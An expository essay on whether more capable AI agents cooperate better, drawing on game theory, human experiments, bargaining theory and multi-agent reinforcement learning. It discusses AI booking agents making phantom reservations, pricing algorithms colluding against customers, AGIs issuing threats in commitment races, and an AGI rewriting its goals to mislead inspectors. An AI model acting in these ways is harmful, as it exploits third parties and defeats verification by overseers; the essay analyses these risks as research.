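The trap is harder to escape with three competing booking systems, as in the original example. The figures below assume that restaurants respond to the average number of phantom bookings across all three, at the strong rate, and ignore the systems' competition for the same tables, which would make things worse. If none makes phantom bookings, each seats 50 per cent of its users. If only one makes a phantom booking per user, it seats 55 per cent. If all three do so, each seats 45 per cent, but a system that stops on its own falls to about 42 per cent. This is a social dilemma,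 in which each system can predict the restaurants' response perfectly and still do best for its users by making phantom bookings.

Trivedi and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that capability will solve the problem. They argue that no system can fully predict how others will respond to it, because large-scale deployment creates situations that have never occurred before and people react to predictions about themselves. If each side models the other's model of it, the reasoning also has to stop somewhere. They compare this to financial markets, where decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts. But a system can become better at cooperating without perfect predictions. The dilemma among the three booking systems is the more serious obstacle, because it would remain even if prediction were perfect.

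Trivedi and colleagues add that accurate prediction wouldn't give a system the right to decide for everyone. In an open society, people expect to be able to contest decisions that affect them, and they may resist even an efficient arrangement that ignores them.

They also reject the idea that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. Competition can favour cooperation when the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats. But AI agents may be anonymous, and a developer can retrain one or release it under another name. This could change if agents had to carry a lasting identity.

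### Can the argument be wrong?

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This can include rivalry between individuals if the rivalry leads to a good outcome. By this definition, cooperation isn't a property of a single model. A model might strike better deals with every partner it meets, and they could still call this a skill rather than cooperation. On that reading, no improvement in a single model could count against their thesis, which would be true largely by definition.

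They do make one claim that evidence could contradict. If scale were enough, they write, failures of cooperation "should diminish with capability", but they think more capable agents instead exploit patterns more aggressively. They cite research in which language models defected and retaliated unforgivingly in repeated dilemmas, but that doesn't show whether more capable models do this more or less. A fairer test would put a system among partners who keep adapting, replace it with a more capable one developed in the same way, and compare what the whole group earns. If the group earned more after the replacement, that could count against their thesis.

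Whether an outcome counts as cooperative depends on who belongs to the group. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing algorithms, each pursuing its own profit, arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. They treat this as a bad equilibrium because customers pay more. For the sellers, though, it is stable and mutually beneficial, and the algorithms reached it without being trained to cooperate. So training that ignores other agents' interests can produce cooperation among a few parties at everyone else's expense.

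Some researchers already train systems with varied partners that learn and respond, which removes the assumption of a fixed world. Trivedi and colleagues build on this work, but they say it still plays only a small part in developing the most advanced models. Developers more often let several agents work together only after each has finished training on fixed data. Trivedi and colleagues also think that training models to be helpful does not make up for this, because the feedback comes from a fixed set of human judgements and other parties can learn to exploit the resulting habits.

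Training with other agents can meet their demand only in part, because simulated restaurants may not behave like real ones, and real ones will adapt again to whatever system comes out of the training. No test before release can therefore meet it in full. The demand makes more sense as a matter of degree, and a developer that keeps retraining on what happens after release already meets some of it. More simply, the restaurants could charge a deposit for every booking and keep it when nobody turns up, which could make phantom bookings unprofitable without any change to how developers train AI systems.

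## Whether more rational agents escape social dilemmas

Better prediction alone would not stop the three booking systems in the restaurant example from making phantom bookings. In other situations, which game theory can identify, a player who reasons further ahead has more reason to cooperate. The analysis below assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, so it leaves out any goodwill that training might give an AI system.

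### Games played once

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one step of reasoning leads to defection, and further thought only confirms it.

Tewolde and colleagues also use a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to invest with a partner and the partner simultaneously decides whether to share the returns.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps the returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | Investor 10, partner 10 | Investor 0, partner 20 |
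| **Investor does not invest** | Investor 6, partner 2 | Investor 4, partner 4 |

Keeping the returns is the partner's dominant strategy, since it yields 20 instead of 10 if the investor invests and 4 instead of 2 if not. The investor has no dominant strategy, because investing is better with a partner who shares and worse with one who doesn't. An investor who ignores the partner's incentives may invest and get nothing. One who considers them will refuse to invest and get 4. This reasoning raises the investor's payoff by 4 but lowers the joint payoff from 20 to 8.

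The traveller's dilemma takes more steps. An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to name a whole-dollar price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, the airline pays that amount to both. If they differ, it pays both the lower price, but adds $2 for the traveller who named it and takes $2 from the other. The table shows what a traveller receives.

| | Other names $2 | Other names $3 | Other names $4 | Other names $5 |
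|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names $2** | $2 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| **Names $3** | $0 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| **Names $4** | $0 | $1 | $4 | $6 |
| **Names $5** | $0 | $1 | $2 | $5 |

Both travellers would be happy to name $5 and receive $5. But naming $4 never pays less than naming $5, and it pays more if the other traveller names $4 or $5, so a rational traveller rules out $5. If both do so, the last row and column of the table can be removed, and $3 then never pays less than $4 and sometimes pays more. Once both have also ruled out $4, $2 always pays more than $3, so both travellers name $2 and receive $2.

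In the traveller's dilemma, each one-dollar undercut looks profitable to the traveller who makes it. Against someone who names $5, naming $4 pays $6, while matching pays $5. But if both travellers drop from $5 to $4, each gets a dollar less.

With prices up to $100, the same elimination takes 98 steps and still ends at $2, but it is much less convincing. A traveller who expects the other to name about $95 should name something close to that, because naming $2 would bring in only $4. Following the elimination to the end makes sense only for a traveller who expects the other to do the same. Optimists imagine a population of AI systems that all reason equally well and know it. Those systems would have that expectation, so in this game they would do worse than a population of less careful thinkers.

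### When the players expect to meet again

Repetition gives a player something to lose by defecting. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, with probability δ of another round after each one. The standard symbols for the payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), R for mutual cooperation (the reward), P for mutual defection (the punishment) and S for cooperating with a defector.

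Both players follow the rule "cooperate until betrayed": each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who keeps to the rule expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the rule is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

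δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can last between two selfish players if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The calculation is the same in every round, so a player who doesn't gain by defecting at the start won't gain by defecting later. The threat is also credible, because once the partner has decided to defect for good, the best reply is to defect too, so nobody has to punish against their own interest.

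In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, better reasoning can support cooperation. A short-sighted player sees only that defecting earns 5 points this round instead of 3, while a player who looks ahead also counts the later rounds of mutual cooperation it would lose.

Under the grim trigger strategy, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, lets cooperation recover if a defector starts cooperating again. It did particularly well in a tournament of computer programs organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

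### When everyone knows the last round

The threshold depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know that it lasts ten rounds, the round-by-round reasoning described earlier, which game theorists call backward induction, leads them to defect in every round. With the same payoffs, two players who cooperate in all ten rounds get 30 points each. A player who defects only in the last round gets 32, but if both do so, each gets 28. A player who expects the other to defect in the last round can then get 30 instead of 28 by defecting from the ninth, but if both do that, each gets 26. Each earlier round of defection gains 2 points for a player who adds it alone and loses each player 2 points when both add it. If both defect in all ten rounds, each gets 10.

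This has the same structure as the traveller's dilemma, with rounds of cooperation in place of dollars. Some evidence suggests that skilled reasoners do follow such chains of reasoning further. In the centipede game, two players take turns, and each can either end the game to their own advantage or let the total grow. Backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) cites research in which people with more skill or training in backward induction came closer to that prediction.

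Experimenters who want to study lasting cooperation therefore hide the end of the game. Li and Shirado told their models only that future interactions were uncertain, not how many rounds they would play. Outside the laboratory, an AI agent may know when a contract ends or that its owner plans to switch suppliers. The more reliably it can plan around such facts, the less it can gain from a partner's future goodwill.

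### Many equilibria

Even above the threshold, cooperation is only one possible result. If a player expects the partner to defect in every round, the best reply is to defect in every round, so permanent mutual defection is always an equilibrium too. With a 0.75 chance of another round and the same payoffs, a player choosing between two simple rules expects these totals:

| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
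|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until betrayed** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. A selfish player should cooperate if the partner has at least a one in five chance of cooperating, but a player can't work out that chance from the payoffs alone. Two players who each expect the other to defect will defect for as long as the game lasts, even if both are perfectly rational.

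There are also unequal equilibria. If the game is likely enough to continue, one player can cooperate in every round while the other defects in every fourth, with any further defection ending the arrangement. The player who defects averages 3.5 points a round and the other 2.25, both more than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. But the players disagree about which arrangement to adopt, so the social dilemma now contains a bargaining problem.

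Proto and colleagues note that in experiments, people who can communicate only through their moves typically settle on outcomes that are simple, roughly equal and about as good for both players as an equilibrium allows. A shared sense of what is simple and fair helps them reach these outcomes, and a group of AI systems might have or lack such a sense regardless of how well its members reason.

### Players who can read each other

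Mutual transparency can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player writes a program to play for it, and each program can read the other before moving. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both cooperate and get 3. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing alone. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

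Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, because one extra space in the code makes two programs different and both defect. The proof-searching programs that George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about avoid this problem because they respond to what the other program will do, however its code is written.

Another solution is for a program to simulate the other player's program and copy its choice. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each needs a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then eventually reaches a program that cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. A program that always defected against this one would average 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

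Simulation weakens Hotz's objection that nobody can understand an advanced AI's weights, because a program can run another program without understanding it. But a player still has to know that the program it ran is the one that will make the real move and that this program can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, and reasoning ability doesn't guarantee either.

Transparency also leaves the problem of choosing an equilibrium where it was. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium as well.

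### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Human experiments test whether better reasoners behave as the theory predicts. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compares repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. It uses each university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test, as a rough measure of the players' ability. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average.

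The result held up under a range of statistical checks, but universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, including student wealth. There is little data on individual pairs. Among twins who played 100 rounds against each other, pairs with higher average IQ cooperated more (a correlation of 0.31). An earlier 150-round experiment found a correlation of only 0.1, which could easily be chance.

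Proto and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 792 people across all versions of the experiment, mostly students who had never studied game theory. Participants first took a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Two days later, they played repeated games for money, in sessions that grouped high scorers together and low scorers together. Nobody told them how the sessions were formed, and only one or two of about 100 people asked afterwards mentioned intelligence.

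The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, with a 0.75 chance of another round. When a game ended, each player started a new one with another partner. Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Over the rest of the session, cooperation in the high-scoring group rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low-scoring group stayed at about 40 per cent.

Under these payoffs, defecting against a partner who cooperates until betrayed gains 2 points at once and then loses 23 points a round for an average of three more rounds. The low scorers nevertheless defected more often right after a round of mutual cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule and can state it but fail to apply it. Each slip was small, but partners responded to it, and the effects accumulated.

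Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. In a repeated stag hunt, where nobody gains even briefly by abandoning a cooperating partner, the two groups cooperated equally well. In a questionnaire, the high scorers were no more likely than the others to say they cooperated because it felt right, which suggests they weren't simply nicer. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, raised cooperation early on, but the effect faded.

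When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, since the threshold for these payoffs is only (50 − 48) / (50 − 25) = 0.08, but it had become riskier. At a 0.75 chance of another round, cooperating until betrayed earns more than always defecting if at least 16 per cent of partners do the same. At 0.5, it takes 38 per cent. Intelligence seems to have helped people keep up cooperation that paid well, but to have done little to establish it where it was uncertain.

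The mixed sessions are the most relevant to exploitation. When high and low scorers played together, cooperation rose among both, and by the end their earnings had converged. Proto and colleagues take this as evidence that the more intelligent players did not profit at the others' expense. They suggest that the high scorers taught their partners, since high scorers responded to defection at least as strictly as low scorers did. Low scorers in low-scoring sessions earned roughly 3 points a round less than those in mixed sessions.

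The study is good evidence that ability can cause groups of people to cooperate under conditions that favour cooperation. The games were simple enough for a typical student to spot the cooperative strategy, so the study mainly tested whether players carried it out consistently. An AI system might be consistent from the start, or might fail in ways that people don't.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players knew one another's intelligence scores. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners had lower scores. In a game where both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different option, the more intelligent players tried to force their own preference. Strong and weak AI agents that can identify one another's models would resemble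 these players more than those in sessions where nobody knew the scores.

Evidence on one-shot games is less consistent. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports a laboratory result that matches theory. But Proto and colleagues cite a trust game in which people with higher IQs sent more money to a stranger, which was further from what theory predicts for selfish players. As recipients, they also returned more to senders who had been generous and less to those who hadn't.

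### Fast and slow decisions

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more to a common project in a four-person game when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. They concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. Li and Shirado saw the same pattern in language models, which cooperated less when they reasoned before answering.

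The human result has not held up well. In one of the original experiments, people under time pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more than people who had to wait. Across 21 replications published together in 2017, all following a plan set in advance, they contributed 0.37 points less, which is effectively no difference.

Much of the dispute concerns people who did not keep to the time limit. In the replications, 66 per cent of those under time pressure answered too late, while only 7.5 per cent of those told to wait answered too early. Counting only people who obeyed brings back a gap of 10.4 points in contributions, but the two groups are then no longer similar. If half of all people always contributed and decided in five seconds, and the other half never contributed and took fifteen, a ten-second limit would change nobody's choice. Yet everyone who met the limit would contribute,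 compared with half of those who had to wait.

In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants and defended a more precise theory. It holds that people learn to cooperate by habit because most everyday interactions are repeated, and cooperating in them is to their advantage. Deliberation then adjusts their behaviour to the situation. It should reduce cooperation in one-shot games, where defecting benefits the player, but not where cooperation is in the player's own interest. This matches what the threshold formula implies for a selfish reasoner. Rand estimated the reduction in one-shot games at about 6 percentage points when he excluded people who had ignored instructions, and about 4 when he included them.

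A later meta-analysis of some 80 experiments, including the 2017 replications, kept those people in and found an average effect of 2.2 points. Most of it came from six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion over reason, which may have hinted that generosity was the right answer. Without those six, the effect was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviewed a wider set of behaviours and concluded that intuition mainly favours self-protection. Intuitively, people avoid harm to themselves, avoid harming others, especially when doing so is risky, and dislike getting less than others do.

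The human experiments therefore give little independent reason to expect language models to cooperate less when they reason for longer. If the models do cooperate less, the cause is more likely to be their training and the one-shot games researchers gave them, in which a selfish player who thinks carefully should defect.

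## Whether more rational agents avoid bargaining failures

Players who see that they would both gain from cooperating still have to agree on terms, and talks can break down even when some deal would leave both sides better off than no deal. War is the most destructive example. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would ever go to war. Both sides know beforehand that war will take lives and money, so they should be able to find a settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting, plus a share of what they save by not fighting.

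### Why rational states fight

Fearon's example is two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of what is at stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

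p − c_A and p + c_B

The more war costs, the wider this bargaining range.

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Some of these disagreements are mistakes, as when analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. More capable advisers, human or artificial, should make fewer of these mistakes.

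Rational parties can disagree about their chances in a conflict because each knows things the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them counter it.

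Uncertainty about the other side's determination has a similar effect. Suppose that A demands part of the $100 and B can only accept or fight. Both know that each has an even chance of winning the $100 in a war and that war would cost A $20. War would cost B either $10 or $40, and A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is $40. Fighting is worth $40 to a determined B, whose cost is $10, and $10 to a reluctant B, whose cost is $40. If A demands $59, B accepts in either case. If A demands $89, only a reluctant B accepts, but A gets 0.6 × 89 + 0.4 × 30 = $65.40 on average. Because this is more than $59, a rational A demands $89 and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

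Better reasoning won't lead A to demand less, because the larger demand is the right choice given what A knows. B can't convince A by saying it is determined to fight, since a reluctant B would say the same. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a reluctant state is less willing to do it. But Fearon points out that such signals often convince because they create a real risk of war.

Two states that hide nothing from each other can also fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A has a 20 per cent chance of winning this year and an 80 per cent chance next year, and war costs each side $10. If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = $150. If it waits, A has no reason to offer it much more than $10 next year, because B would then expect only $10 from a war. Even if A hands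 over the whole $100 this year, B gets only about $110 by waiting.

Both would prefer a deal that gave B $155 and A $45 over the two years, since A can expect only $30 from a war this year. But B would have to receive $55 of its share next year, when A would have no reason to pay that much. B attacks now because it expects a worse deal later. Powell (2006) likewise links several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. AI systems could face the same problem if developers keep replacing some of them with much stronger ones.

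Fearon also considered whether rivals fight because some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. He found this explanation less convincing, since rivals can usually pay one another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that an indivisible prize doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. But the loser of a draw still has to honour the result, so the rivals face a commitment problem again.

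### What private information costs

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) examines how private information affects bargaining between the owner of an object and a potential buyer. It assumes that each knows only their own value for the object, that the two values are independent, and that each value could lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Under these conditions, no voluntary procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it.

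The theorem covers every procedure, including long rounds of haggling, as long as each side responds as well as it can to the other. Under any of these procedures, each side could instead tell its true value to a representative who then bargains exactly as that side would have done. Neither side would gain by lying to its own representative, so it is enough to study procedures in which both sides report their values honestly. A perfectly skilled and loyal AI agent is a representative of this kind, so the theorem still applies when each side has one.

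In the standard example, the seller's cost *c* (what the object is worth to the seller) and the buyer's value *v* each lie between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, the object changes hands at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, both use simple linear rules:

seller asks ⅔*c* + ¼

buyer offers ⅔*v* + 1/12

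The offer reaches the asking price only if *v* − *c* is at least ¼. The table shows outcomes for a seller's cost of 0.30, which makes the asking price 0.45.

| Buyer's value | Buyer's offer | Possible joint gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | No sale |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | No sale |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Sale at about 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Sale at about 0.57 |

If every worthwhile sale took place, the average joint gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, or 1/6, where *d* is the difference between value and cost. Sales happen only when *d* is at least ¼, so the integral starts at ¼ and the average gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible gain. Only 56 per cent of worthwhile sales go through, but the lost sales are those with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure achieves a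 higher average gain in this example.

Greater skill doesn't recover the other 16 per cent, because it leads each side to misstate its value. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 who faces an honest seller gains 0.09 on average by offering 0.6 and 0.12 by offering 0.4, because the better price more than makes up for the lost sales. Two perfect strategists together gain at most 9/64, compared with the full 1/6 for two honest bargainers.

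A broker could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither could then gain by lying, since their report would affect whether the sale took place but not their own price. But the broker would lose *v* − *c* on each sale, which is the entire gain from trade and averages 1/6 over all meetings. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

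The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's cost is always either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia showed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade also becomes possible if the traders dislike risk enough. That is less likely to help software agents, since an agent that makes thousands of small deals has little reason to avoid the risk of losing one. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost. If so, the AI agents that Krier hopes will reduce transaction costs could remove the need for a phone call and still miss worthwhile deals.

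If an agent buying something could work out the seller's cost, it could offer slightly more than that and complete every worthwhile sale. The joint gain would rise to its maximum, but almost all of it would go to the buyer.

### What advanced AI systems could solve

Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni asked in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems about as capable as people across most tasks, would escape these problems. The main part of their analysis, in Clifton's post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, assumes agents that always choose the action with the best expected result. It traces costly conflict between them to private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination, in which the agents fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome.

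AGIs might deal with private information by proving what they know. If states can prove their strength, a strong state will want to, because weaker rivals will then give way. Any state that stays silent must then be weaker than the strongest, so the next strongest also prefers to prove its strength, and so on until rivals take silence as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unravelling. In the sale above, buyers with low values would prove them first, to justify a low price, and the others would follow.

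Unravelling can fail when proving one thing also reveals another, as it would have for Japan. Clifton suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what the parties need to reach a deal. An AGI could also reveal its secrets only to a rival that had committed not to exploit them. When agents can make such conditional disclosures and commitments, an efficient equilibrium always exists. They could make a treaty binding by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out, much like the merged AI that Dai proposed.

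Clifton gives several reasons why more rational agents might not avoid bargaining failures. An AGI that takes the time to build a more transparent successor may fall dangerously behind its rivals. AGIs may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves, so early AGIs might be little better than people at avoiding war. These are problems of timing, and developers can influence which abilities arrive first. A more permanent obstacle is that some facts may be too complex to prove. If the only way to find out how hard a civilisation would fight is to run an enormous simulation of it, its rivals may never be able to check.

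Partial progress could make conflict worse. An AGI that gets somewhat better at making binding commitments may use them to threaten others more often, and it has to carry out the threat whenever a victim refuses to give in. Clifton says that internal modelling supports this concern, but the modelling is unpublished, so outsiders cannot assess it.

Disclosure and commitment also do little about agents that want conflict. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as a gain. In Fearon's example, if each state valued every dollar that war cost the other at 50 cents, war would be worth $40 to each instead of $30, and the bargaining range would shrink from $30–$70 to $40–$60. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would care so much about harming others that it had no reason to avoid conflict, but milder spite makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. Training could produce spite if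 developers select agents for beating their opponents, because an agent then benefits from giving up one point to make its rival lose three.

### Racing to commit first

In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly can't turn forces the other to swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will want to commit before others do. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in, and gives in to any threat it believes, so whoever commits first can get most of what is at stake. If two agents commit before learning what the other has done, both may be bound to a disastrous outcome.

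Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A can get up to 100 points, and B gets 100 minus half of what A gets. The Nash solution gives A 100 and B 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If A has committed to the first rule and B to the second, they will fight, even though neither was trying to exploit the other.

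Kokotajlo argues that even a wise agent that foresaw the danger of committing too early might not wait. He compares waiting to cooperating in the centipede game. All agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the rest. A highly capable system might therefore make its most important commitment while it still knew very little. He is not certain that this is a serious problem, and it depends on agents being able to bind themselves irrevocably.

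Even agents with good judgement can race to commit to incompatible demands when they can't immediately verify each other's commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes two AIs that can each build a successor that will demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has built, both may lock in the demand before discovering the clash.

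A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), proposes graded punishments to limit the damage when two sides make incompatible claims. Suppose each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. But if both claim 60 and apply the same rule, each is left with 20, so the scheme works only if the two sides guess each other's claims fairly accurately. The author later found a possible flaw. It may be better to give in to an opponent who committed without knowing that you would, and stubbornness then becomes advantageous again.

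Another approach is to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, a developer could give an AI a harmless extra goal, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds, and have it respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its owner. A rival could then threaten to simulate clouds and expect the same concessions. If the AI refused, the rival would carry out the threat by simulating clouds, which would hurt nobody.

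DiGiovanni warns that AIs or the people overseeing them may still reject such arrangements, or first make commitments that rule them out. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied versions that rely on promises others can check only afterwards. They found that in some settings it is computationally hard even to decide whether a safe improvement exists. Agents that bargain better won't automatically develop or adopt this approach. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni outlines ways to test current models for reasoning that would hinder it.

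### What verification assumes

Optimists reply that AI systems will be able to verify and disclose far more than people can. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

The reply assumes that an inspector can read an AI's goals and that the AI did not choose those goals to gain a bargaining advantage. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argued that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening. This would work only if others could see at least part of those goals, so transparency would create the incentive to rewrite them. In Fearon's example, an AI could rewrite itself to stop caring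 about the $20 cost of war and then invite an inspector, who would correctly report that it would accept nothing below $50. If both sides did this, they would both accept only an exactly even split, and if either then came to enjoy fighting, no split would be acceptable to both.

When an AI bargains for a person, that person may have private information that the AI lacks. A buyer who values an object at 0.6 can tell the agent that the object is worth only 0.5 to them. The seller could then inspect every part of the agent and find only the lower figure. To remove the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, the seller would also need proof of the buyer's true valuation.

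## Reinforcement learners in simulated commons

The agents in the bargaining models above already know what game they are playing, but reinforcement learners have to discover it by trial and error. They are not trained on human text, so any cooperation between them can't come from norms learned there. They are therefore a fairly clean test of whether getting better at pursuing one's own reward leads to cooperation.

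Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran such a test at DeepMind with two simple video games, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In sequential social dilemmas, a learner has to learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which brings more reward, and one may be much harder to carry out than the other.

### Apples and wolves

In the Gathering game, two players move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed time. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues counted how often each player fired while both were in the game, and treated frequent firing as defection.

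In the Wolfpack game, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure of defection was how often a wolf captured the prey alone. Some pairs cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while in others the first wolf to find the prey waited for its partner.

Each player was a small neural network that used an image of its surroundings to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring. The two networks learned separately, each treating the other as part of the environment.

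The researchers first varied the environment. Players fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the partner could share in it from farther away. Both games had only two players, so these results don't show what happens in larger groups.

They then varied the learners themselves, with these effects:

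| Change to the learners | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More firing | More lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less firing | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger neural network | More firing | Fewer lone captures |

The first row is surprising, because in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a player who cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate. In Gathering, firing takes time now and brings extra apples later, so it appeals only to a patient agent. With the default setting, an apple 25 steps away counts for 78 per cent as much as an apple now. If each step of delay cut the value by 10 per cent instead of 1, it would count for 7 per cent. The argument for cooperation in repeated games also assumes that players foresee retaliation by their partners, and these learners did not reason about each other in this way.

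Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games, which Leibo and colleagues explain by extra capacity helping agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, a player can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but has to track and aim at a moving rival to defect. A wolf can chase the prey alone without regard to its partner, but has to coordinate to hunt in a pack. Google DeepMind's (2017) summary of the work adds that the larger networks in Gathering fired more at every level of scarcity it plotted.

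This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared only two network sizes and did not test the explanation separately, for example by making the beam easier to aim. If the explanation is right, the small networks in Gathering cooperated partly because they were bad at defecting, which is the kind of false reassurance the Cooperative AI Foundation warned about.

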